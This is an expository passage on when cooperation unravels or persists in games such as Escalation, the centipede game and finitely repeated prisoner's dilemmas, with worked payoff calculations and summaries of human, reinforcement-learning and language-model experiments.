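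The same thing can happen in Escalation. Let k be 1.5, and suppose there is a 20% chance that the partner is reliable, failing 1% of the time, and an 80% chance that it is unreliable, failing half the time. After two joint steps, the probability that it is reliable has risen to 49%. The next step still has an expected value of −0.03 points, so an agent following the one-step rule would stop. But that small expected loss buys information about which kind of partner the agent has, and the one-step rule leaves out the value of that information. An unreliable partner would probably fail soon, and a reliable one would bring many more points. On average, continuing to the end of the episode is worth about 10 points more than stopping.

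A partner's reliability can also depend on the streak. If the partner faces the same growing penalty, it may become more likely to leave as L increases. If its failure rate is 1% at L = 1, 2% at L = 2 and so on, the limit at k = 0.9 is 10, compared with 110 for a partner whose rate stays at 1%.

Mutual doubt can shorten cooperation further. Suppose two agents usually stop together at ten, but each thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other will leave a step early. At L = 9 and k = 0.9, p* is 0.89, so 80% confidence isn't enough and both leave at nine. If each then has the same doubt about the other staying until nine, both leave at eight, and so on. The process stops at a streak of five, because the fifth step, taken at L = 4, needs only 78% confidence. At k = 1.5, it stops at three. Similar backward reasoning removes all cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round,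 but here it removes only the steps that require more confidence than the agents have.

Some agents are designed to adapt to their partners. Liu and colleagues trained agents to predict the other agent's actions and let them keep updating those predictions after training. Paired with a non-cooperative partner in Escalation, these agents averaged 0.175 points, compared with −0.545 for agents without the prediction task. An agent facing an adaptive partner can't treat e as fixed, because its own earlier moves may change e.

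Failure rates also change over training, usually downwards, as agents explore less. In their own games, Leibo and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 10%. If a partner in the four-move version of Escalation followed that schedule and otherwise always chased the light, its failure rate would fall from 75% to 7.5%, because a quarter of its random moves would still land on the right square. At k = 0.9, the longest streak at which another step is worthwhile would rise from 0 to 1 when half of the partner's moves are random, and to 13 at the end of the schedule. It would stay at 13 as long as 10% of the partner's moves remained random.

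The agents may not reach a higher ceiling. If a pair learned to stop at two steps while both agents were unreliable, stopping there remains an equilibrium after their mistakes disappear. At k = 0.9, an agent that tried a third step alone would lose 1.8 points, so both would have to change at about the same time.

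## Rising costs of each cooperative act and rising gains from leaving

In Escalation, an agent is penalized for taking a joint step only if its partner doesn't take it too. The growing penalty therefore gives an agent a reason to stop only if its partner might stop first. In other games, an agent can gain by defecting even when its partner is certain to continue. Each cooperative act may reduce the agent's reward more than the last, or the reward for leaving first may grow. In either case, expected defection at the last step can lead agents to defect one step earlier, and so on back to the first step.

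### When each cooperative act costs more than the last

Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Let the cost depend on the streak length, written c(L), and never fall as L grows. The first defection by either agent ends the partnership for good. After L joint steps, the agent's payoffs for the next round are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
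|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c(L) | −c(L) |
| Defect | b | 0 |

Fear and greed both equal c(L), so they rise together. Defecting saves c(L) in the current round whatever the partner does, so an agent has a reason to cooperate only if doing so secures enough benefit later.

Suppose b is 10 and successive acts cost 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and so on. The sixth act and every later one cost more than they bring. Both agents would lose points by cooperating at that stage, and each can get 0 by defecting, so neither cooperates. The fifth act is therefore the last that either could hope for. An agent that withholds it while the other cooperates gets 10 instead of 1 and loses no future cooperation, because there would be no sixth act. The same reasoning removes the fourth act, then the third, the second and the first. Each agent forgoes 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 25 points because of the cost of a sixth act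 that neither would have performed.

Now let the costs run 1, 3, 5, 7 and then stay at 8 forever, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. An agent that defects on the plateau saves 8 once. It also loses 2 points in every later round, and those are worth 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 18 today. Cooperating is better as long as the partner does the same. Earlier acts cost less and have more ahead of them, so the threat of ending cooperation for good supports them too. In general, the threat can sustain a constant cost c if

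c ≤ γ(b − c) / (1 − γ), which simplifies to c ≤ γb

Game theorists usually write the discount factor as δ and the condition as c ≤ δb. Here the limit is 9. If costs levelled off at 9.5, both agents would still gain half a point from each round of cooperation, but the later rounds together would be worth only 4.5, while defecting would save 9.5. Cooperation would unravel from the plateau back to the first round, even though both agents would benefit from it in every round.

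Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection from the first round remains an equilibrium. Suppose the partner will either cooperate for as long as the agent does or defect now. With costs that level off at 8, the critical belief p* is 0.04 at the first act, where the agent risks 1 point for the chance of a whole partnership. It rises to 0.44 once costs level off and stays there. In Escalation, the one-step p* keeps rising towards 1.

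The condition also assumes that no round is known to be the last. If the last round is known, the end-game effect makes cooperation break down even when cooperating requires little sacrifice.

### When the prize for leaving grows

The centipede game is the standard game with a growing prize. According to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Robert Rosenthal introduced it in 1981 to show how counter-intuitive backward induction can be. Backward induction solves a game by working out the last decision first and then moving back one decision at a time. The centipede game got its name later, from a version with 100 moves.

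Two players take turns. Each can take the larger share of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the pot grow and hands the choice to the other player. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine, gives the payoffs of a four-move version that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used in the laboratory:

| How the game ends | Player A gets | Player B gets |
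|---|---|---|
| A takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| B takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| A takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| B takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Both always pass | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, B gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so B takes. A expects only $0.80 from passing at move 3, so A would take $1.60 instead. B, expecting that, would take $0.80 at move 2 rather than get $0.40. So A takes $0.40 at move 1, and the players finish with a total of $0.50 instead of $8.

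Players take out of greed only at the last move, where taking earns them more than passing. At each of the first three moves, a player who was sure the other would pass next would do better to pass. Players take early because they fear the other will take first, and that fear stems from the gain available at the last move.

Growing stakes do not by themselves make passing a worse bet. Suppose A passes at move 1 and plans to take at move 3. A loses 20 cents if B takes in between and gains $1.20 if B passes, so A breaks even when B passes with probability p* = 1/7, or about 0.14. Every amount doubles from one move to the next, so p* is also 1/7 at moves 2 and 3. p* rises only when the possible loss grows relative to the possible gain. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a six-move version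 in which the pot grows by a constant 40 points per move and the taker gets three quarters of it. The same calculation gives p* values of 0.14, 0.33, 0.45 and 0.54 over the first four moves. Growth by a constant amount makes each pass a worse bet than the one before, as it does in Escalation.

Learning agents can face such a prize outside the centipede game. Tang and colleagues trained agents to play Agar.io, an online game where a large cell can swallow a smaller partner.

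### Why a fixed end does not unravel Escalation

Backward induction rules out cooperation only if defecting has the higher payoff at the last decision. In Escalation it does not, because an agent that leaves a willing partner loses a point even at step 50. The induction therefore cannot rule out cooperation there, so it has no basis for ruling it out at step 49.

If the agents moved in turn, backward induction would favour cooperation. In a version of Escalation Pong where the rally ends after exactly 50 hits and players never miss by accident, the player due to make the last hit earns a point by hitting and nothing by missing, so it hits. The player before it expects this and also hits, and the same reasoning applies back to the first hit. This holds however large the penalty is.

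Cooperation in the grid game would unravel if the points an abandoned agent loses went to the agent that left instead of to nobody. With k = 0.9, leaving at the last step would earn 44.1 points and continuing would earn 1. Both agents would leave then, so both would leave at the step before, and so on back to L = 2, where leaving earns 1.8. At L = 1, leaving earns only 0.9, less than the 1 point for a joint step, so the agents would complete only two of the 50 joint steps. The penalty is the same size in both games, so its size alone does not determine whether cooperation unravels.

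### How people play the centipede game

In McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, players seldom followed backward induction, which recommends ending the game on the first move by taking the larger share of the money. The paper reports that 138 students played for cash in seven sessions, and that nobody met the same opponent twice. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, a page on an economics teaching site, the first player took the larger share immediately in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with higher payoffs. Only one student took it at every opportunity.

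The students became more likely to take with every move, though, and later games in a session tended to end sooner, so they were not simply trusting each other. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the study with ten rounds per treatment and found somewhat faster unravelling.

McKelvey and Palfrey's first explanation was that a few players are altruists who like to pass. A selfish player who believes this has a reason to pass early and take later. They then tested the idea with a pot that started evenly split and never grew. Each pass made the split more unequal, so even an altruist should have taken at once. Engineering & Science reports that more than half of these games still went past the first move, but ended quickly after that.

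McKelvey and Palfrey, with Mark Fey, next tried the quantal response model, which has no altruists. In this model, everyone means to take but sometimes makes a mistake, mistakes that lose more are rarer, and everyone knows this about everyone else. The model fitted both experiments. The low critical belief in the growing-pot game helps explain the fit, because a player who expects the other to pass one time in six, even by accident, already does better to wait.

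### Learning to cooperate, then to stop earlier

A centipede game ends at the first defection, whereas a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds continues, so players can retaliate, forgive or try again. The backward-induction solution to the repeated game is still to defect in every round.

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 students play 25 ten-round games, with a new opponent in each game as far as they knew. Mutual cooperation paid 60 pfennigs a round, mutual defection 10, and defecting on a cooperator 145, which left the cooperator with a loss of 50. In the first game, only 2 of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then defected to the end once one of them had defected. By the 13th game, 16 pairs did. (Pairs that cooperated for all ten rounds also counted.)

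Once the students had learned this pattern, they began planning to defect earlier. Selten and Stoecker worked out when each student intended to defect, partly from the reasons the students wrote down. The average intended defection round fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. It fell in all six groups, but the group averages in the final game ranged from 5.5 to 9.0.

In Selten and Stoecker's learning model, a player whose opponent defected first may plan to defect one round earlier next time. A player who defected in the same round as the opponent may also do this, but with a lower probability. A player who defected first may wait one round longer next time, since the opponent might have kept cooperating. Because this last reaction prolongs cooperation, defection need not keep moving earlier until no cooperation is left, and Selten and Stoecker did not claim that it would. Only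 21 of 585 observed reactions went in a direction that the model excludes.

Later experiments produced results that seemed to conflict on whether experience shortens cooperation. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five of these experiments and ran a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 games against changing partners. The new experiment tested two sets of payoffs, each in games of four rounds and games of eight. In both sets, each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" game, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" one.

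To predict first-round cooperation, Embrey and colleagues compared two policies, always defecting and cooperating until someone defects. Rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, ℓ the loss from cooperating alone and H the number of rounds. If the partner plays the cooperative policy with probability p, cooperating earns pH − (1 − p)ℓ and always defecting earns p(1 + g). The two are equal at

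p* = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

A longer game lowers p* because the pair can earn more together, while a player who cooperates until the first defection can still be exploited only once.

| Game | p* | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Average round of first defection, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 1.7 |
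| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 5.3 |

Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that gave two of the games the same p*. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, although one was twice as long. This counts against the common view that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds.

In the easy eight-round game, overall cooperation rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth. Two kinds of learning produced this rise and fall. In the early games, many students switched between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settled on cooperating up to some round and defecting from then on, which raised cooperation in the early rounds. The share of play that fitted this pattern rose from 57% to 89%. But students also learned to defect earlier,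 since the best reply to a partner who defects from round 7 is to defect from round 6. The round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

An experiment that stops after ten games may show only the rise, and so may a short training run. These results also involve both meanings of "stop", because players plan when to stop within each game and plan to stop earlier as they gain experience.

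Cooperation can unravel very slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. First-round cooperation stayed above 80% in the easy eight-round game but soon fell below 10% in the other three games. When they put the simulated students from the easy eight-round game into the difficult one, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs mattered more than who was playing.

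*Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-run Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* followed 94 people through up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came progressively earlier for several days, but a group of persistent cooperators kept cooperation from unravelling completely.

### Partnerships that start small

So far, the rules have fixed the costs and prizes. If partners can choose the stakes themselves, they have good reasons to start low. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) models two players who each know whether they want a lasting partnership or would rather betray the other, but don't know which their partner prefers. If the stakes start low enough and rise gradually, two players who want to cooperate can do so even when each is initially pessimistic about the other.

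A simplified example shows why the stakes have to rise gradually. Suppose each joint step at stake s earns s, a betrayed agent loses 5s, and only one partner in five is trustworthy. With γ = 0.9, endless cooperation at a stake of 1 is worth 10. Starting at that stake has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so a cautious agent refuses. Starting at a stake of 0.1 limits the loss from betrayal to 0.5.

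However, an untrustworthy partner might cooperate at first and wait for a bigger prize. If it cares only about a prize proportional to s, it gains nothing by waiting when the stake grows by at most a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%, per step. At that rate, the stake takes 22 steps to reach 1. The slow start reduces the value of a good partnership from 10 to about 3.2, but the expected value of beginning is now 0.2 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.24.

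Escalation also starts small, since an agent risks nothing on the first step and little on the second. But only the penalty grows, and each joint step is always worth one point. In Watson's partnerships, the benefits grow along with the risks, so partners who get through the low-risk early stage have more to gain from continuing.

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) explains gradual cooperation without assuming any doubt about the partner's type. In its model, players can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it, so they can punish a partner only by refusing further increases. If a player made its whole contribution at once, its partner would have nothing more to gain by reciprocating. Each increase must therefore be small enough for the prospect of later ones to justify it. When payoffs change smoothly with the level of cooperation, cooperation never reaches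 the level that is best for the players jointly, however patient they are. Near that level, a further increase adds almost nothing to the joint payoff but still lowers the payoff of the player that makes it.

### Learning agents and language models

Independent learners that start with random play should go through phases similar to those of Embrey and colleagues' students. In the four-move centipede game, if each agent at first passes half the time, passing at move 3 earns A an average of $3.60 and taking earns $1.60. Early training therefore favours passing there, as it does at moves 1 and 2. Taking earns more from the start only at move 4. Once B learns this and passes there less than one time in seven, taking becomes better for A at move 3. The same change then happens at move 2 and finally at move 1.

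Exploration could prevent this. If an agent chose between its two moves at random more than about 29% of the time, it would pass often enough to keep its partner passing. Reducing exploration during training would cause the collapse in this game, whereas in Escalation it makes a partner more reliable. These predictions come from the payoffs, not from measurements.

Researchers use the centipede game to test reinforcement learners. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a six-turn version and describes stopping on the first move as optimal, which is the backward-induction answer. However, a learner that stopped at once would earn less than one that waited if its partner often passed.

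Saponara and colleagues put eight language models through two six-move games with their reasoning modes off. If nobody took, the players got nothing in one game and equal shares in the other. The backward-induction solution to both games is to take immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-split game, while its GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, almost always took from the third move on. Several other models took on most moves. Three of the eight, including GPT-5.4 Mini, passed a test of the rules less than 23% of the time, so their choices may not reflect the game's incentives.

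Most of the models played much the same way whichever ending they faced, but people's play changed with the ending. The human data come from *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), in which 164 people played with the zero ending and 162 with the equal split. The chance of a fair split led players to go beyond narrow self-interest.

Saponara and colleagues also steered the models by giving each one records of how real participants had divided points between themselves and someone else, and telling it to act accordingly. More generous records generally made the models less likely to take, which brought their play closer to the human data. In the zero-ending game, though, a coin flip at every move still matched human play better than all but two of the models did.

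The models chose a move at each point separately and learned nothing from one game to the next, so the study shows how they play on first encounter. It doesn't show whether their cooperation would break down with experience, as cooperation did when Piche and colleagues trained language models on each agent's own reward.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and multiplied all the payoffs by a common factor. Defection was very frequent when the stakes were very low, but Mistral Large defected more as the stakes rose. This scaling changes neither p* nor the equilibria, so backward induction can't explain either pattern.

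## How the rules of the game lengthen or shorten cooperation

Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments suggest that lowering the penalty multiplier k lengthens streaks in Escalation when the other rules stay the same. Researchers have seldom varied the other rules one at a time. For each rule change, the table lists the expected effect, based on the payoffs, and the kind of game the evidence comes from.

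| Rule change | Predicted effect in Escalation | Tested with a growing penalty? | Tested with fixed payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the penalty | Longer streaks, if the cap is low enough | Only by removing the penalty altogether | Yes, by varying a constant cost |
| Make the leaver pay a share | Longer streaks | Yes, for an equal split | Yes |
| End the game at random | Less risk in continuing late in a streak | No | Partly, through the discount factor |
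| Let play go on after a joint exit | Shorter streaks, but more of them | No | No |
| Hide L | Fewer agreed stopping points | No | Only indirectly |
| Let agents change partners | Shorter streaks | No | Yes, but it helps cooperation there |
| Add players | Shorter streaks | No | Yes |

### A cap on the penalty

If the penalty is capped at C and agents count only the next reward, the critical belief p* levels off at C/(C + 1). When k is 0.9, a cap of 4.5 takes effect at L = 5 and holds p* at 0.82. Two agents that are each 85% sure the other will cooperate at every step would continue to the end of the episode, but without the cap they would stop after seven joint steps.

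A cap that is too high has no effect. If the partner fails with probability e at each step, continuing indefinitely is worthwhile only if the cap C is at most (1 − e)/e. This limit is 19 for a partner that fails 5% of the time, 9 for one that fails 10% and 4 for one that fails 20%. With a partner that fails 20% of the time, an agent should therefore stop after five joint steps with or without a cap of 4.5.

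There seem to be no experiments with a capped penalty, but Tang and colleagues tried the extreme case by removing the penalty during training. Their agents learned the policy that has the highest reward in the original game. This suggests that agents could find the light together often enough to learn from it, and that the penalty was the larger obstacle.

A capped penalty eventually behaves like a constant one, so the level of the cap matters. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) compared different constant costs of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperative act gave the partner 5 points and took 1, 2 or 3 from the agent. The 25 agents were divided into five teams. The experiment also varied how often teammates met and how much weight agents gave to their own reward, their team's and everyone's.

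At a cost of 1, agents trained only on their own reward learned to defect almost immediately. Agents trained only on their team's reward learned to cooperate in five of nine settings, even though the payoffs favoured defection in eight. When agents gave one fifth of the weight to their own reward, cooperation held up at a cost of 1 but was lower at a cost of 3. The cost was fixed within each run, so these agents never experienced a rising cost.

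### Who pays the penalty

In Escalation, the abandoned agent pays the whole penalty. Suppose instead that the agent that leaves pays a share s of it. Continuing is now worth p − (1 − p)(1 − s)kL, counting only the next reward, and stopping is worth −pskL, because the partner may have been willing to go on. The two are equal at

p* = (1 − s)kL / (kL + 1)

After ten joint steps at k = 0.9, p* is 0.90 under the original rule, 0.45 if the two agents split the penalty equally, and 0 if the agent that leaves takes the whole penalty. With an equal split, p* stays below one half after any number of joint steps, so continuing is always the better choice when the partner is equally likely to continue or leave.

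Making the agent that leaves bear the whole loss has a drawback if agents make mistakes. Suppose an agent accidentally steps off the path 5% of the time and its partner never does. At k = 0.9, each joint step after the 21st loses the agent points on average, but leaving deliberately would lose it about 20 points at once, so it can stop without a large loss only if both agents exit together.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained some pairs of agents on the average of their two rewards, which is equivalent to splitting the penalty in Escalation equally. A joint step still earns each agent one point, but a penalty of 9 becomes a penalty of 4.5 for each. These pairs generally coordinated better than selfish ones.

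### A fixed or random end

Now let the game end at random, with a chance δ of going on after each step. A pair that continues until the game ends can expect 1/(1 − δ) more joint steps, counting the next one. For an agent whose partner will either leave now or stay to the end, the critical belief is

p* = kL / (kL + 1/(1 − δ))

The table uses k = 0.9. With δ = 0.98 the expected number of steps is 50, the same as in the fixed game, and with δ = 0.9 it is 10.

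| Joint steps so far (L) | Fixed end at 50 steps | Random end, δ = 0.98 | Random end, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

The fixed game and the longer random game hardly differ at first. By L = 40, the fixed game has only ten steps left, while the random game has an average of 50 left, so continuing the random game requires much less confidence. But a random end doesn't help against a partner that fails at a steady rate, because the stopping rule compares only the gain and loss from the next step and so gives the same limit in both games.

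Escalation Pong has a random end, but Peysakhovich and Lerer didn't compare it with a version that lacked one. The closest evidence comes from work on the discount factor γ, which can also represent the chance that a game continues. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* when cooperation is stable among Q-learners, agents that estimate the long-run value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate.

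In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by giving up c so that its partner gains b, and it remembers only the previous round. One stable policy cooperates until either agent defects, then always defects, and it requires γ > c/b. The other, called win-stay lose-shift, cooperates after any round in which both agents did the same thing and defects otherwise. An agent that defects on such a partner saves c but loses b − c in the next round, when both defect, and then cooperation resumes. Defecting therefore lowers its return if γ > c/(b − c).

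With b = 5 and c = 1, these thresholds are only 0.20 and 0.25. In simulations by Geng and colleagues with γ = 0.999, agents that began by defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift. The unforgiving policy has the lower threshold but became unstable when γ was high and exploration was rare.

They also studied a game in which the benefit falls from 5 to 2 after any defection and recovers after a round of mutual cooperation. Cooperating at both levels is stable if γ exceeds one third. As in Escalation, past behaviour changes the stakes, but here the loss from defecting does not grow with the length of the partnership. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium only if agents value the future, whereas in Escalation it is an equilibrium even if they don't, and valuing the future only lowers the confidence that cooperation requires.

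Randomness elsewhere in a game can work against cooperation. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained agents on eight versions of a grid stag hunt. The reward was 25 for hunting together, 2 for foraging and −1 for hunting alone, so hunting was the better choice if the partner was at least about 12% likely to join in. When the stag moved towards the nearest agent, pairs learned to hunt together most of the time. When the stag moved at random, they ended up almost always foraging in three versions out of four. The light in Escalation also moves at random, but only to a neighbouring square, and both agents see where it is before they move.

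### Leaving together and starting again

If play goes on after a joint exit, the agents can give up a dangerous streak and begin a safe one. Suppose k is 0.9, the partner fails 10% of the time, and the pair needs four steps to regroup whenever a streak ends, whether by a failure or by agreement. An agent's average reward then depends on when the pair plans to leave:

| Planned joint exit | Average points per time step |
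|---|---|
| After 3 joint steps | 0.33 |
| After 6 | 0.38 |
| After 10 | 0.35 |
| Never | 0.06 |

The best plan is to leave after six joint steps. The sixth has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 points, which is more than the 0.38 per step that the pair earns by repeating its cycle. The seventh has an expected value of 0.36, so the agents do better to spend that time resetting their streak to zero.

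Over 50 steps, this plan earns about 19 points. If ending the streak ended the game, the best plan would be to stop at ten joint steps, for an average of 3.7 points. Allowing restarts shortens each streak but increases the total amount of cooperation. If regrouping took only one step, the best exit would come after four joint steps. With a partner that fails 5% of the time and four steps to regroup, the best exit would come after ten, compared with 22 in a game without restarts. A pair that never fails has no reason to leave.

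A learning agent following a plan like this could easily look as if it had become too cautious to keep cooperating. No published experiment on Escalation reports whether agents follow such a plan. Checking would require recording the length of every streak and whether the agents left together.

### Whether agents can see the streak length

Both agents need to know L to leave together at six. An agent that can't see L and has no memory must also treat every step of a streak alike, which lowers its reward when the penalty grows.

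With k = 1.5 and a partner that fails 10% of the time, stopping after six joint steps earns 2.7 points on average, but an agent that can't see L can't do that. Its best policy is to leave with a probability of about one in six at each step, which earns about 1.5 points but makes it a much less reliable partner.

Peysakhovich and Lerer thought that payoffs change smoothly with risk because many streak lengths are possible. If they were right, hiding L from agents without memory should make cooperation closer to all or nothing. An agent with memory can keep its own count, as Tang and colleagues' agents had to. Their training split each episode into stretches of about ten steps and carried the memory from one stretch to the next, so the network had to learn to track streaks of up to 50 steps from much shorter pieces. Nobody has trained the same agents with L visible and then hidden, so the size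 of the effect is unknown.

### Freedom to change partners

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can change partners can defect, leave and do the same to someone else. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) studies how cooperation can survive this when a new partner doesn't know an agent's past, and its solution is to make the beginning of every partnership unattractive.

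In their example, two agents each earn 4 if both defect, 5 if both cooperate a little and 8 if both cooperate fully. An agent that defects earns 11 if its partner is cooperating a little and 14 if its partner is cooperating fully. Suppose everyone plans to defect in the first round, cooperate a little in the second and cooperate fully from then on, starting again with a new partner if anyone departs from the plan. An agent that cheats during full cooperation gains 14 − 8 = 6. Over the next two rounds, with a new partner, it earns (8 − 4) + (8 − 5) = 7 less than if it had stayed, so a patient agent doesn't cheat.

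If the plan skipped the second round, an agent could alternate between payoffs of 4 and 14 by repeatedly switching partners, averaging 9 instead of the 8 from honest cooperation. Berker and Conitzer call the low-payoff opening a hazing period. They prove that the best stable plan always consists of such an opening followed by one level of cooperation forever, though finding the opening that sacrifices the least payoff is computationally hard in general. Their plans give both players the same actions, but *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) shows that both can do better if they follow different plans.

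Learning agents can develop a hazing period without being programmed to. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) trained 20 Q-learners on a prisoner's dilemma. The rewards were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting on a cooperator, who received 0. After each of the 20 rounds in an episode, either agent could leave its partner, and if either did, both returned to the pool. Each agent had one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

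Within 100 episodes, the agents had learned to defect on new partners. Cooperation in later rounds became common only between 100,000 and a million episodes. By five million, about 75% of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. Most agents defected first, stayed with their partner anyway, and then either always cooperated or copied their partner's last move. When the researchers assigned partners at random instead, the population quickly settled on defection.

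Many of the agents also learned when to leave a partner. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes four simple rules that a designer could impose: stay only after mutual cooperation, stay only after mutual defection, always stay, or always switch. Russell and colleagues imposed none of these. In later rounds, their agents mostly either stayed with any partner or left those that defected. In the first round, however, some exploited partners that cooperated and then left them.

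Giving agents more freedom, with separate policies for the first round, the second round and all later ones, made the result worse. Mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes, and most agents now defected in the first two rounds. Berker and Conitzer's condition helps explain why. Compared with cooperation, an agent loses 2 points in one round of mutual defection, which only equals the 2 points it gains by cheating. Over two rounds it loses 4, which is enough to deter cheating.

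The longer opening can't explain the whole decline, since one extra round is only 5% of a full 20-round partnership. Russell and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of possible policies and to frequent switching, which make it hard for agents to learn which behaviour earns the most reward in the long run. This is also the closest thing to a test of how agents behave when they can distinguish more streak lengths, but the payoffs stayed the same in every round.

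Changing partners would probably have a different effect in Escalation because new partnerships there have no hazing period. The first joint step earns a full point and carries no risk. An agent facing the risk of a long streak could restart without its partner's agreement, and the partner would take the penalty. If finding a new partner took four steps and every partner failed 10% of the time, the earlier calculation would apply, and leaving after six joint steps would be best. A designer could discourage this by giving no reward for the first few steps with a new partner, but that would make an already sparse reward harder to find.

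### More than two players

Suppose five agents must all step onto the light, and any agent that steps on without the full group receives the penalty. At L = 5 and k = 0.9, an agent must be 82% sure that all four others will continue. If the others choose independently, each must be about 95% reliable. When each partner fails 5% of the time, the longest streak at which another step is worthwhile falls from 21 with one partner to 4 with four. Even at a 1% failure rate, adding those three partners reduces it from 110 to 27.

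Geng and colleagues found a limit on group size in a game with a shared fund. Each contribution is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among the group. The factor drops from a high value to a low one with a probability equal to the share of members who defect, and it recovers only when everyone contributes. Contributing at both levels is stable for groups of n agents if

n < r_high + γ(r_high − r_low)

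as long as the last term is at least 1. With factors of 2.8 and 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit is 4.4, so cooperation can be stable in groups of up to four. In simulations it emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

Agents that belonged to fewer groups also learned to cooperate sooner, apparently because each update averaged over fewer interactions and was more affected by chance. Geng and colleagues saw the same effect in a two-player stag hunt, where agents that started out defecting stopped sooner when they learned from smaller batches of experience. Cooperation was risk-dominant in that game, but in Escalation at k = 0.9, stopping becomes risk-dominant after two joint steps, so noisier updates may not help there.

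Peysakhovich and Lerer tested whether a few prosocial agents, which also value other agents' rewards, could lead a group of five to cooperate. In each round, every agent played a stag hunt with all its neighbours, making a single choice of whether to hunt that applied to every game. In a star network, where four agents are connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would learn to hunt. Each outer agent had only one partner, and that partner was now more willing to hunt. When all five agents were connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

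The weak-link game was harder still. Each of the five players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received A times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. If A is 3, for example, a player who raises effort by one unit gains 2 points if the other four do the same and loses 1 otherwise. Raising effort is therefore worthwhile on average only if the chance that all four do so exceeds one third. If they choose independently, each must be more than about 76% likely to raise effort. Even when A was high and all five agents were prosocial, they coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium. Five-player Escalation would depend on the least willing agent in the same way.

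## Finding the first reward when only joint success pays

An agent can't learn the value of cooperating until it has cooperated. In Escalation, two untrained agents reach the light together only by chance, and each further joint step takes more luck. The growing penalty makes learning harder because most early attempts to continue end in a loss.

### The odds of a lucky streak

Suppose the two agents and the light start on random squares, the light stays put, and each agent picks one of four directions at random at every step. An agent that moves into the edge of the grid stays where it is, the rule Tang and colleagues state for their companion game, Monster-Hunt. At any step, each agent is then equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares. Both are on the light with probability 1/625, and exactly one is with probability 48/625. Even if lone visits changed nothing, a 50-step episode would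 average only 0.08 joint visits.

The next joint step is easier because both agents are now next to the new light. The chance that both follow it is again 1/16, and the chance that they do so n times in a row is (1/16)ⁿ.

| Further joint steps in a row | Four moves | Four moves plus staying put |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 25 |
| 2 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 625 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 15,625 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.0 million | 1 in 9.8 million |
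| 10 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 95 trillion |

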